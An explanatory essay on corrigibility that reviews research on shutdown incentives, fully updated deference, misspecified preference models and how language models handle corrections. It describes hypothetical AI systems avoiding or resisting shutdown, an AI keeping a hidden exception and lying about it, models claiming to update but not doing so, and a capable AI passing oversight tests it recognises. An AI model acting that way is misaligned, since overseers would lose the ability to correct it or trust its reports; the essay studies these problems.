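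Learning more about the person makes this robot worse. Before it knows *θ*, it values the risky action at 28 on average, and once it learns that *θ* is 1, it values the action at 54. Similarly, if the designer's assistant correctly learned that the designer feels strongly about the old projects, but mistook this for a wish to be rid of them, each angry complaint would make it more inclined to delete them.

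Carey considers several remedies. If the code forces robots to shut down when told to, people can order every robot to take the safe action and shut down any that disobey. This is worth 0.9 on average, because nine robots in ten work properly. But a robot may avoid the situation where the switch works if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes the working robots shut down too. If the reward exactly offsets what a robot would lose by shutting down, even a trivial benefit from avoiding the switch is enough to make the robot avoid it.

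A shutdown button is for cases where other precautions have failed, so it shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being free of errors. Carey therefore favours a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi also stops relying on uncertainty and makes deference a separate goal that outweighs the task. Such remedies can stop an assistant that misunderstands the designer, but they don't correct its reading of "clear out".

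The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate in which Milli and colleagues disagree with Carey about whether it is desirable that uncertain agents may disobey. Their results are compatible, because disobedience can help people when the system understands what they want better than their orders convey, but can be disastrous when the system wrongly believes it does.

### Fully updated deference

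A system that defers to people because it is uncertain may stop deferring once it thinks it has nothing more to learn from them. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this the problem of fully updated deference.

In Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander describes an AI that thinks people want one of three things: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It considers each equally likely. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The AI concludes that people don't want blue paperclips, but it still can't tell which of the other two they want.

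If the AI guesses what people want, it has a 50% chance of being right. It should let the programmer switch it off if people, pursuing their own wishes, would then achieve more than half of what the AI could have achieved by guessing correctly. The argument for allowing the shutdown gets stronger as the number of possible wishes grows. With 100 equally likely wishes, a guess has only a 1% chance of being right, so people would have to achieve only a little more than 1% of what the AI could have achieved with a correct guess.

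MIRI points out that the AI could instead refuse to be switched off, find out which wish is the right one, and fulfil it. A very capable AI would expect to do this better than people could, so it would prefer this to being switched off. It could resist before it finishes learning, because it can foresee that it will learn more if it stays on.

People want neither red paperclips nor yellow staples, though if they did, they might be glad that the AI had stayed on. In Alexander's telling, the AI asks people for their favourite colour, learns that it is red, and fills the universe with red paperclips. The designer's assistant could make the same kind of mistake on a smaller scale. It might ask which projects to delete first, whether to empty the recycling bin afterwards and whether to send a report, and get an honest answer each time. When the designer then says "stop", the assistant has a detailed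 and well-confirmed account of a wish that the designer never had.

Russell, whose research centre developed the assistance-game approach, disputed the argument in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published. He said the AI could become certain of something so bad only if its designers had given every better possibility a probability of zero. If its model left out people's true wishes but included something close enough to give them 99.9% of the possible benefit, they would probably still do far better than they could unaided. He also pointed out that staying on to observe people is itself an action, so unless it is guaranteed to be harmless, the AI has a reason to ask about that too.

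Yudkowsky replied that an AI doesn't have to be certain to stop asking, only to expect that no further evidence is worth collecting. He thought any learning rule people currently know how to write would by then have led the AI far from what they value. Alexander declined to choose a winner, but concluded that the two sides disagree mainly about whether an AI can end up with a wrong model of people that nobody can correct.

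In a rebuttal of the MIRI argument, Ivan Vendrov tried to separate the problem of deference from the problem of misspecified models. He considered an AI that gives people's true wishes some positive probability and resists being switched off because it believes that would be bad for them. He argued that if the AI is right, its resistance serves their interests, and that more capable systems should be wrong less often. Vendrov concluded that the MIRI argument combines two other worries: that the AI's initial beliefs may exclude the truth, and that competition may favour systems that are good at getting things done over systems with accurate beliefs.

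One reader objected that making an AI more capable won't remove a mistake built into its rules for working out what people want, because the AI wouldn't regard it as a mistake. The sign error Carey describes is an example. A more capable robot with the same error would learn *θ* faster and pursue the wrong action more effectively.

In a comment on the rebuttal, Christiano argued that setting misspecification aside leaves out what worries many researchers. They expect any model of human values to be wrong somewhere, and they hoped that a corrigible AI would spare them from getting it exactly right. The problem of fully updated deference is that uncertainty alone can't do this, since the result still depends on what the AI believes after seeing all the evidence. Vendrov largely agreed but still saw uncertainty as a useful stopgap that could make more capable systems safe to use for a while.

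Vendrov's diagnosis seems right, but it doesn't make the argument about self-correction work. That argument has to cover cases where the system has left out what the person meant, because that is when an honest misunderstanding is most likely to survive correction.

Christiano was less worried about the practical consequences than this might suggest. He thought uncertainty about what people want was very unlikely to lead an AI to kill everyone, since people so obviously want to stay alive. He also thought systems could plausibly learn to be corrigible directly from people's preferences, as his 2017 essay had proposed. In that case, a fully updated assistant that has learned that people want it to stop when they say "stop" will obey, however wrong it is about old projects.

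### Noticing that nothing fits

A system can't learn a hypothesis it has ruled out, but it may be able to notice that none of its remaining hypotheses fit. Suppose the designer objects to five clear-outs in a row, and each reading the assistant is considering gives an objection only a 5% chance. If the objections are independent, the chance of all five is about 3 in 10 million (0.05⁵). Comparing the readings won't reveal the problem, because they all fit equally badly, but such a low probability is a reason to suspect that the assistant is missing something.

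Milli and colleagues propose a similar test. The robot obeys every order for a trial period and checks whether it can find wishes that would make each one the best choice. If it often can't, it is probably missing features and should keep obeying. In their simulations, a robot that used its first ten orders this way did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

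Carey shows how a faulty robot could pass a trial that tests whether it can predict a person's choices. Suppose the robot records a good action and a bad one as the same action. The person chooses the good one every time and the robot predicts each choice perfectly, but it does the bad one when the trial ends. Similarly, the designer's assistant might record both archiving and deleting as "removing a project from the folder". After watching the designer archive ten projects, it would be confident that it understood, and would start deleting projects.

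Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, developed a more continuous measure and tried it on a robot arm. People correct the arm by pushing it while it moves. In simplified form, the robot assumes that

*P*(push | *θ*, *β*) ∝ exp(−*β* × cost of the push and the resulting movement)

Here *θ* is how much the person cares about each feature the robot knows about, such as distance from the table. Movements that suit those wishes have a lower cost. As in the earlier model of the designer and the logo, *β* measures how reliably the person's actions serve their wishes. Other methods usually fix *β* in advance, but Bobu and colleagues let the robot estimate it from each push. If *β* comes out low for every *θ*, no wish that the robot can represent explains the push well, so the robot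 changes its beliefs very little.

Twelve people tested the method by correcting a robot arm that carried a cup either too high above the table or at the wrong angle. When the robot's model included the feature they were correcting, the new method performed about as well as one with a fixed *β*. When the model lacked that feature, the fixed method learned the wrong things about other features, while the new one ended up significantly closer to the movement people had been told to teach. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method.

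They didn't report that the robot understood them significantly better or was better at completing the task. The method kept the robot from learning the wrong thing, but couldn't teach it about a feature it didn't have.

The robot can also fail to detect a goal it can't represent when one it can represent happens to fit the person's movements. In a separate test, people guided the arm to keep a cup of coffee away from their bodies, a goal the robot could not represent. From one starting position, some of their movements also kept the cup away from a laptop, and the robot confidently concluded that those people were protecting the laptop.

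This becomes more likely as the set of hypotheses grows, because one of them can nearly always explain a single correction. Bobu and colleagues say that a robot with a richer model needs many varied corrections before it can tell that none of its hypotheses fit. Developers therefore face a trade-off, because extra features made the robots in the obedience study more willing to follow orders but can also make a misreading harder to detect.

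A robot that detects a poor fit still has to choose how to respond. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with a person could stop and ask for clarification, while one doing its own task near a person could discard the correction and carry on. Discarding an unexplained push may be sensible if the person has bumped into the arm, but if the designer's assistant discards an unexplained complaint, it will keep deleting.

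The robot can't make this choice from the measure alone, because a low *β* has two explanations. The robot's list of wishes may be incomplete, or its model of how people act on their wishes may be wrong. The designer's assistant can respond to five baffling complaints by doubting its own two readings or by deciding that the designer is confused, and *β* is the same either way. For future work, the researchers suggest that a robot could switch to a richer set of hypotheses when none of its current ones fit, although it would then need more data. The assistant could get that data by asking the designer an open question, such as "What did you want to happen to these projects?", instead of offering another choice between two kinds of deletion.

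## How language models respond to being corrected

An equation set how much the robot arm learned each time a person pushed it to correct it. Nobody has written such an equation into a language model, so researchers have to correct the model and see what it does.

A model can reject a valid correction or accept a mistaken one. Suppose the assistant archives the projects, as the designer wanted, but the designer looks on the wrong drive and complains that the assistant has deleted everything. If the assistant gives in, it might conclude that the designer dislikes archiving. The complaint would then have caused an honest misunderstanding.

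Let *r* be the share of objections that are sound, *k* the chance that the assistant keeps a wrong reading after a sound objection, and *y* the chance that it drops a right reading after an unsound one. If there are only two possible readings, responding to objections changes the share of right readings by

*r*(1 − *k*) − (1 − *r*)*y*

An assistant with *k* at 30% and *y* at 50% keeps a wrong reading after 30% of sound objections and gives up a right one after 50% of unsound objections. If 80% of objections are sound, its share of right readings rises from 20% to 66%. If only 30% are sound, the share falls from 70% to 56%, and the assistant would have done better to ignore every objection.

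People are usually right about what they want, so when the designer says what "clear out" meant, the main danger is that the assistant sticks with its misreading. Giving in too easily does more harm when the complaint depends on a factual claim, such as which drive holds the files.

Researchers need to know the right answer to tell sound corrections from unsound ones, so most experiments use trivia, mathematics or code rather than questions about what the principal wants, which only the principal can settle. The experiments also don't establish what the model is trying to do. A model that ignores feedback in them might be sincere, or it might have no aim that concerns its user, so it isn't yet a counterexample to the claim that sincere systems accept correction. But a sincere assistant built from the same kind of model would need the same ability to take in a correction and act on it.

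### Good feedback that models fail to use

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, gave models feedback that was close to ideal. A model answered a question, and if the answer was wrong, a second model explained the mistake. The second model had the correct answer and, for some questions, a full worked solution. Software removed the correct answer from the feedback so that the first model couldn't copy it. The first model then tried again, for up to ten rounds, and could see all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them. The questions ranged from trivia to competition mathematics, and the models included Claude 3.7, with and without extended thinking, and several of Meta's Llama models.

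Models improved least when told only that an answer was wrong, and most when a stronger model explained why. Even then, their accuracy levelled off below what they would have reached by using all the feedback.

The researchers had another AI model classify the problems that Claude 3.7 still hadn't solved after ten rounds of feedback by the cause of the failure. Depending on the task, the second model classified 63% to 100% of them as failures to use the feedback, and at most 31% as the result of poor feedback. Human annotators checked a sample of these labels and agreed with 96% of them.

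The boundary between these categories isn't always clear. When asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, Llama 4 Scout chose wheat. The feedback criticised it for settling on one crop and advised it to find out which had come first, without naming the crop. It chose wheat again, but a person might have found this advice unhelpful too.

Vague advice can't be the whole explanation, though. That question had four options, so a model that stopped choosing rejected ones would have found the right answer after at most three corrections. Ten rounds would be enough even for a question with ten options. But some multiple-choice questions were still unsolved at the end, which means the models were repeating answers that had already been rejected.

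Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations for why models resist correction. Using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how familiar a subject was, they found no consistent link between familiarity and resistance. Questions that took more reasoning steps didn't produce noticeably more resistance. Different models also resisted correction on largely different questions, so the questions themselves probably weren't the cause.

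Confidence did predict resistance. To measure it, the researchers sampled 50 answers to a question, grouped identical ones and calculated the semantic entropy:

*H* = −Σ *P*(*c*) log *P*(*c*)

Here *P*(*c*) is the probability of each distinct answer *c*. *H* is 0 if all 50 answers agree and about 0.69 if they split evenly between two answers. Feedback closed almost none of the gap between a model's initial accuracy and a perfect score when *H* was low, but 40% to 80% of it when *H* was higher.

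The Bayesian account of a confident assistant would predict this, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The models produced the 50 answers after seeing the feedback, so a model that kept giving the same wrong answer counted as confident. The measure of confidence therefore partly measures resistance to correction, which confidence is supposed to explain.

After receiving feedback, the models replied more than 95% of the time that they understood it and more than 96% of the time that they would update their view, but they often failed to update it. The designer's assistant might likewise reply "Understood, I'll archive them from now on" and then delete the next batch. That reply could make the problem worse, because a reassured designer has less reason to check.

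Simple remedies helped, but the models still fell short of the target. Jiang and colleagues increased the randomness of the Llama 4 models' answers with each round, which made the answers more varied but added few right ones. They then generated 25 answers per round and discarded any that the model had already tried, which helped considerably more. Training models to use feedback might work better, but the researchers had too little computing power to try it.

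Developers have since replaced the models in this study. The test was also harder in one respect than most corrections of a misunderstanding, because the feedback did not include the answer. The designer can say "I meant archive them", which leaves the assistant much less to work out.

### Repeating a mistake without believing in it

The software that runs an AI agent usually keeps a failed command and its error message in the transcript so that the model can learn from them. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested whether small models learn from such errors. The six models had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind commercial agents.

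Most of the tests took place in a simulated office, where the models could look up contacts, write files and schedule events. Gumaan stopped each task at one point and took a faulty command, such as one with a missing argument. The test compared how likely the model was to write that command before and after the transcript showed it failing. If *a* is the command, *C* the transcript before the attempt and *E* the error message, the change is

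log *P*(*a* | *C*, *a*, *E*) − log *P*(*a* | *C*)

The average was positive for all six models, meaning that failure made each model more likely, on average, to write the same command again. Across the models, the average was 17.38, or about 1.03 for each token, the small unit of text that a model writes at a time. Each token of the failed command therefore became roughly 2.8 times as likely (*e*^1.03). When Gumaan compared four possible commands, the failed one's share of the probability rose from 6% to 54%.

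Gumaan also checked what a model would write if it always chose its most likely next token. Before the failure, the models never produced the faulty command. Afterwards, they reproduced it exactly in 19% of cases on average. The shift in probability was general, but the exact repetition came mostly from one model family. The three SmolLM2 models repeated 43%, 41% and 27% of the commands, while the other three models repeated 3%, 0% and 0%.

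To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply, "Call recorded." The transcript then contained the text of the command but no sign that it had failed. Any increase in this version comes from having the text in view, and the rest of the increase comes from the error message. For the smallest model,

23.92 = 21.69 (text of the command) + 2.23 (error message)

Overall, the text accounted for 83% of the effect. The error message in this environment slightly increased repetition, perhaps because explaining a mistake means naming parts of the command again.

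A second environment, in which models repaired faulty Python programs, gives the clearest evidence that misunderstanding the message isn't the main problem. In one of the SmolLM2 models, the error messages lowered the log-probability of repeating the faulty program by 0.67, but having the program in the transcript raised it by 71.02.

A system can therefore fail to correct itself even when it doesn't doubt the person correcting it. A model that copies earlier text may interpret the designer's complaint correctly and still write another deletion command because the previous one is in its context. The confident assistant in the Bayesian account, by contrast, keeps deleting because it gives its own reading more weight than the complaint. More evidence about the designer's wishes would help that assistant to some extent, but it wouldn't remove the text that the other model is copying.

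In Gumaan's tests, a shorter error message, a longer one with a hint about the right command, and an instruction not to repeat failed calls all had no measurable effect on how likely the model was to repeat a failed command. Quoting the failed command again in the error message made repetition somewhat more likely, and so did each further failure of the same command. Replacing the command with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect.

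Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work through 24 tasks by itself:

| What the harness did after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed commands that repeated an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the command and the error message | 42% | 31% |
| Also told the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| Replaced the command with a description | 33% | 16% |
| Deleted the failed attempt | 33% | 80% |
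| Kept the command but blocked exact repeats | 42% | 8% |

Deleting the failed attempt caused by far the most repetition, although it seems a natural way to stop a model copying it. Deletion returned the model to the transcript that had produced the attempt, and a model that always picks the most likely token will then repeat it. The designer could make a similar mistake by closing the session and typing "clear out the old project files" into a new one. To get a different result, the designer has to say "archive" in the new request.

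Blocking repeated calls prevented most of the repetition but didn't help the model solve more tasks. Telling it not to repeat calls did seem to help it solve more, although the drop in repetition was small enough to be chance. These differences are tentative because they come from 24 tasks and one very small model, and Gumaan doesn't claim to know why the instruction seemed to help.

It is also uncertain how far the findings extend to the large models that people use as agents. Within each family, larger models showed a weaker effect, mainly because they copied less. If a line fitted to all six results is extended, the effect would reach zero at about 38 billion parameters, but that estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion when one model at a time is left out, and Gumaan advises against relying on it. The mistakes were also about tools and programs, and an assistant can make such mistakes while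 understanding its principal perfectly.

### Early assumptions that outlast new information

People often explain what they want a little at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions into pieces to test how models handle this. In one example, a simulated user first asks how long it will be until Jay is ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes.

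The study covered 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Models performed 39% worse on average when they received the instructions piece by piece than when they received them all at once. They did worse even though, on tasks with a single right answer, they could make several attempts and the conversation ended as soon as one was correct.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and Hayashi compared the best and worst of ten attempts at the same task (the 90th and 10th percentiles). The best attempts were only 16% worse than with complete instructions, but the gap between best and worst more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. Making the models' choices as predictable as possible still left a gap of about 30 points.

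Laban and Hayashi attribute the problem partly to models answering too early. The model guesses at missing details, offers a full solution and then relies on that solution when the user supplies the real details. The designer might ask the assistant to plan the clear-out, then mention two messages later that clients sometimes order reprints. An assistant that has already written a deletion plan might add an exception for posters, even though the remark was a reason to drop the plan.

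More reasoning didn't help by itself. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, got lost about as badly as the others. Their answers were 33% longer on average, and longer answers tended to contain more assumptions.

Restating the instructions recovered some of the loss. On four of the tasks, two models scored as follows, out of 100:

| How the model received the instructions | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
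|---|---|---|
| All at once, in the original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All at once, as a list of the pieces | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then everything again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it began with the full list, but only 76.6 when it received the same list at the end of a conversation. So the 14-point difference must come from the earlier conversation, which included the model's own premature answers. The drop resembles the copying that Gumaan found, although Laban and Hayashi didn't separate copying from a mistaken belief about what the user wanted.

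The result suggests that when a conversation goes wrong, starting a new one with complete instructions may work better than continuing to explain. This doesn't conflict with Gumaan's finding about deleted attempts, because the new conversation begins with information the old one lacked.

This experiment comes closer to an honest misunderstanding than a trivia test does, since the missing pieces are often things the user wants. But the simulated user only added details and never objected that the model had misread the request. Saying "No, I didn't mean that" might work better than adding another detail. Splitting instructions into so many pieces is also artificial, though GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had the problem with as few as two. Laban and Hayashi think real conversations probably go worse, because their simulated user always supplied everything the model needed. The strongest models they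 tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have since been superseded, so the size of the loss may have changed.

### Giving up a right answer

The same model can both cling to an answer and overreact to criticism of it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) separates the two tendencies with an experiment in which models chose between two latitudes for a city. The researchers then told the model how an invented AI adviser had responded and how accurate that adviser was. They could make the adviser agree, disagree or give no answer, and could control whether the model saw its own first answer.

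Gemma 3 12B, the main model tested, changed its answer much less often when it could see that answer. When the adviser disagreed, the model switched in 39.2% of cases with its first answer visible, compared with 85.0% with it hidden. Seeing its own answer also made the model more confident when the adviser gave no answer. Its confidence was then 21 percentage points too high on average, although it had received no new information.

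Copying was only part of the reason. In another test, Kumaran and colleagues asked a model which of two numbers was even, then replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own answers, so its answers still depended on the question. But the question was very easy, and a model may rely more on its earlier text for questions it can't answer.

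The experiment also makes it possible to say how far a model ought to move. Suppose it is 80% sure of an answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should become

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%

The model should keep its answer, but with less confidence. When Gemma wasn't shown its first answer, however, disagreement changed its confidence by an average of 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule required. At that rate, the 17-point drop in this example would become a drop of about 43 points, leaving the model 37% confident, low enough to switch answers. Agreement changed Gemma's confidence by only 1.095 times the correct amount.

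With two options, Bayes' rule says to switch only if the adviser is more likely to be right than you are. Gemma switched far more readily:

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Switch if your confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma usually gave up answers it was 75% sure of when an adviser with 50% accuracy disagreed, even though that accuracy is no better than chance on a question with two answers.

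These thresholds come from tests that hid the model's first answer, but in an ordinary conversation an assistant can see what it said. When the model could see its answer, disagreement still had about twice the effect it should have had, after the researchers allowed for the extra confidence that comes from seeing the answer. The two biases had opposite effects on confidence, and together they left Gemma about 9 points too confident on average. Even with that average, the model could have dropped many right answers and kept many wrong ones.

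GPT-4o showed both tendencies too. OpenAI's o1-preview also preferred answers it could see, but the researchers couldn't access the probabilities needed to measure its overreaction. A small DeepSeek model couldn't follow the advice at all, so the pattern isn't universal. All of these models are old by late 2026 standards. The newer models in *Pushback in a Haystack* also let many false statements pass, but the users in that study weren't correcting the models.

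The designer also deserves more trust on this question than Kumaran and colleagues' adviser does on geography. An AI adviser that is right about latitudes 70% of the time deserves limited trust, but the designer knows far better than the assistant what "clear out" was supposed to mean. If the designer says "I meant archive them", an assistant that accepts this at once is behaving well, even if the same readiness would lower its score on a geography test.

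If the designer says "you deleted everything", the assistant can check, and may find all 40 projects on the archive drive, where the designer wanted them. An assistant that apologises without checking might restore last month's backup over them and lose any changes the designer has made since.

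## Whether small misunderstandings shrink over repeated rounds

An assistant that handles one correction badly may still improve over fifty corrections. Developers can also retrain it or replace it with a better version, which the argument about a single misunderstanding leaves out. Christiano thought that this longer process has a basin of attraction, a range of starting points from which it moves towards the same end state, just as a marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom.

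### A ravine instead of a balance beam

Christiano points out in *Corrigibility* that agents generally prefer to build agents that share their own preferences. An agent with a distorted idea of what its overseer wants would therefore pass the distortion on, and its successors might add to it. But a corrigible agent prefers successors that share the *overseer's* preferences. It may know those preferences only roughly, but it knows the overseer would like it to understand them better.

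Suppose the studio replaces the designer's assistant every spring, and the old assistant writes instructions for the new one. The first assistant thinks "clear out" means "delete". If it only wants an empty folder, it tells its successor to delete old projects. If it wants whatever the designer wants, it can add that this is only its interpretation and that the successor should check it. The second assistant then starts with the same mistaken belief but is more likely to correct it.

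On this view, developers only have to get a system's values close enough to people's that it helps correct the remaining differences. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where the slopes guide a walker back, rather than along a balance beam. He also expects that when people combine AI systems into a more capable one, its values may drift, but it will keep trying to correct the drift unless the drift destroys its corrigibility.

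Christiano called this picture a simplification. He had no doubt that some small changes to a system would make it lose its corrigibility, so developers would have to choose designs whose likely successors stay corrigible. He also granted that a system that learns corrigibility through training may fail to apply it reliably, and that learned corrigibility doesn't protect against this failure. Yudkowsky worried that a system might seem corrigible while it was less capable than people, then behave in extreme ways when it became more intelligent and reconsidered the same principle. Christiano thought this unlikely because he expected corrigibility to shape how the system reasons rather than to be a principle it examines.

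The claim is that a system both stays correctable and becomes more correctable. It stays correctable if it notices and repairs changes that would make it harder to correct. It becomes more correctable if it starts out only partly so and helps people supply what is missing. A system can do one without the other, since an assistant might stop on request for years without getting better at inviting complaints, while another might improve for ten versions and then lose its correctability in the eleventh. To stay correctable, a system has to keep the property through every new version. If each new version had a 2% chance of losing it for good, the chance of keeping it through 20 versions would be only about 67% (0.98²⁰).

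In an online discussion of the idea, a critic argued that a system can change in a million ways as it learns, and something would have to pull it back from every one. Shah replied that a single argument can cover them all. Most ways of handling a glass would break it, but homes are full of unbroken glasses because people choose the ways that don't. An intelligent system that wants to stay corrigible would likewise choose changes that keep it corrigible.

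This is a good answer for changes the system chooses and understands. The critic was more worried about changes the system doesn't foresee, since no system can predict its own future thoughts. For example, an AI might come to care about its overseer's friends and decide always to help the overseer, except in acting against those friends. If the overseer later falls out with a friend and orders the AI to obey without exceptions, the AI might keep the exception and lie about it. Each step towards this could seem harmless to an AI that began by caring about its overseer.

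### Errors about being corrected

Some errors are easy to fix because they don't interfere with the means of fixing them. *On corrigibility and its basin* (Hobson, 2022) defines the basin as all the programs that human programmers could steer to full corrigibility. Its example is an AI that is perfectly corrigible except that it shuts down whenever it sees a picture of a banana. The programmers can ask whether it has any glitches and then tell it to remove this one. They can just as easily change which of two contradictory instructions it follows, or how many questions it asks before acting.

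On this definition, the size of the basin depends on the people as well as the program. Hobson notes that an empty programming window would be in the basin for someone extremely good at writing AI, but not for Hobson with a week to think. The basin is smaller for a developer who understands the system poorly.

If the designer's assistant is wrong only about what "clear out" means, it is much like the banana AI. It listens when the designer explains, so the error can shrink. An error about corrections, such as mistaking complaints for grumbling, may last much longer.

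A simple model shows how much this matters. Let *y* be the share of corrections that the assistant takes to mean the opposite of what the designer intended. The designer tries to correct this habit too. Each correction that the assistant takes properly weakens the habit, and each one that it takes backwards strengthens it. Suppose that in each round *y* falls by half the difference between the two shares:

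new *y* = *y* − ½[(1 − *y*) − *y*]

If the result is below 0 or above 1, *y* stops at that limit. Two assistants that start out fairly similar then end up at opposite extremes:

| Round | Assistant that starts at 40% | Assistant that starts at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% |
| 1 | 30% | 70% |
| 2 | 10% | 90% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% |

The edge of the basin is at 50%. Patient correction fixes the assistant below that point but makes it worse above it. The faulty robot in Carey's example, which became more determined to do harm as it learned more about the person, is well beyond the edge.

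Ignoring corrections is much less dangerous than misunderstanding them and applying them in reverse, as long as the assistant doesn't ignore all of them and the designer has time to wait. If the assistant ignores a share *y* of corrections and applies the rest properly, each round lowers *y* by ½(1 − *y*). Even an assistant that starts by ignoring 90% of corrections ignores none after six rounds.

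### The space probe

Another participant in the online discussion compared a corrigible AI to a space probe that people can reach only by radio. If the probe accepts new software by radio, engineers can change almost anything about it, including the programming language in which it takes instructions. If they choose an awkward language, the next upload will be harder, but they can still switch back. The engineers keep bringing the probe back to the centre of the basin because they want it to work. But if they accidentally upload broken software, the probe can no longer receive updates, so they can't correct the mistake.

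NASA lost the Viking 1 lander in almost this way, as Yudkowsky recounts in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). Viking 1 landed on Mars in 1976, and by 1982 its batteries were wearing out. Engineers sent new software to make them last longer, but the update accidentally overwrote the program that pointed the antenna. Without that program, the lander could not receive a repair.

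*Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (Mudgway, 1983), an official account, explains why the lander was so vulnerable. One of its two radio receivers had failed. The other was permanently connected to an antenna that had to point at Earth, so contact in both directions depended on the pointing program, which engineers had written to work until 1994. In August 1982, experts reviewed how the batteries were performing and how the operators had been reconditioning them. This led to a new plan for charging and running the batteries, and the operators watched its effects carefully. The signal disappeared after one of the uploads, and NASA gave up in March 1983 after trying for four months to restore it. Mudgway doesn't identify the fault, but NASA now blames a faulty command from 11 November 1982.

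While trying to fix the batteries, the engineers accidentally changed how the lander received instructions. Ordinary corrections to an AI can have similar side effects. Suppose the designer, tired of nightly reports, tells the assistant to write only when something has gone wrong. The request is reasonable and the assistant understands it. But the assistant now decides what counts as wrong, and it doesn't count deleting finished projects. By fixing a small annoyance, the designer has lost the reports that would have revealed the larger misunderstanding.

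Unlike the Viking engineers, who could not walk over to the lander, the designer can open the folder, read the logs or uninstall the assistant. Yudkowsky argues that being able to send repairs makes a remote system safer but no less remote. The Viking comparison therefore applies best to an AI that people can no longer inspect, stop or replace, and is much less worrying for one that they can.

### Errors that appear only when conditions change

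In December 2025, the alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen argued in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* that the process would stall even if the system kept accepting correction. Gillen accepts that corrigibility lets engineers keep testing a system, understanding its faults and designing repairs. But he expects them to run out of visible faults well before they have fixed the important ones.

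He compares the task to building a new kind of cargo ship. The builders can test it as often as they like, but only on a lake, and they have to promise the customer that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Early versions leak or handle badly when loaded, but the builders find and fix these problems on the lake, and soon the ship passes every test. The harder part is preparing it for a storm, which puts more stress on the structure than any lake test does. The builders have to estimate the force of the largest waves, calculate how strong each part must be and test the parts one by one. They also have to allow for rust, sea life, minor collisions and the crew's mistakes.

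Careful builders can succeed, but only if they have a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. If they fix only the problems that appear on the lake, the ship won't be strong enough for the ocean.

For an AI, the lake is the period when it has little control over its situation, has learned little since training and hasn't thought about how to improve itself. Developers test it and remove the bad behaviour they find. Then they use it for research, and those conditions gradually change. By the time it has helped run ten large projects, it may have redesigned parts of itself with the engineers' approval, learned to avoid its own common mistakes and thought hard about why it does what it does. Gillen compares this stage to the storm. Flaws that made no difference in the tests can now change what the AI tries to do.

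Developers also find it harder than shipbuilders to make good repairs. The easiest way to remove a bad behaviour is to train the system on examples of it. The behaviour goes away, but the developers don't know whether they removed its cause or taught the system to pass the test. If they only taught it to pass, they also lost the evidence that something was wrong.

Gillen illustrates the hidden flaws with examples from human psychology, to avoid arguing over how future AI will work. People may have habits that please their parents and teachers, then drop those habits after examining them closely. Someone may behave well by imagining what a mentor would say, but do this only on subjects where the mentor knows more. As the person learns, the imagined mentor has less and less influence.

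The designer's assistant could have the same flaw. Suppose it asks before deleting anything because it assumes the designer knows the files better. In the first year this is true, and the assistant asks in every test. By the fourth year it has read every file and the designer has forgotten most of them, so it stops asking, although nobody has changed its instructions and it is still trying to help.

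A basin seems like it should help here, because a system that wants people to correct it should warn them about such flaws. Gillen answers that the AI may find some problems by looking inward, but is guessing about most of the important future changes, just as the researchers are. In its first year, the assistant may never have considered why it asks, in which case it can't warn the designer that the reason will one day disappear. An AI that merely answers questions truthfully would help even less, since people would have to know what to ask.

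### Whether the system could raise the alarm in time

One reader asked Gillen why the AI couldn't notice a problem as it begins and report it while it still wants to. Gillen agreed that this could happen, particularly if the AI's view of how much its overseer knows changed gradually. But he expected many changes to be sudden, just as people usually realise all at once that they don't endorse a habit.

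The reader replied that people often keep a habit long after they stop endorsing it, and that religious believers often lose their faith in stages. Gillen thought this was a decent analogy and compared the developers to a pastor who tries to catch each doubt early. He added that an AI doing AI research would have far more power to change itself than a person trying to break a habit has.

The example of the assistant that stops asking supports the reader's position. The assistant learns about the files one at a time, so it probably has months in which it could write, "I now know most of these projects better than you do. Should I still ask?" If the answer were yes, it would have a new reason to ask that doesn't depend on who knows more. Much therefore depends on how quickly such changes happen in real systems, and neither side had measurements.

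Developers could also try to watch for the changes by introducing new conditions slowly, testing and retraining throughout, and reading the AI's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Gillen doubts this would add much. A very capable AI that found it would rather not be corrigible might recognise the tests and pass them. A flaw may also leave no trace in the AI's reasoning until the AI meets the conditions that reveal it. If worrying thoughts did appear, he expects developers would retrain the system until the thoughts stopped, and then trust it with more.

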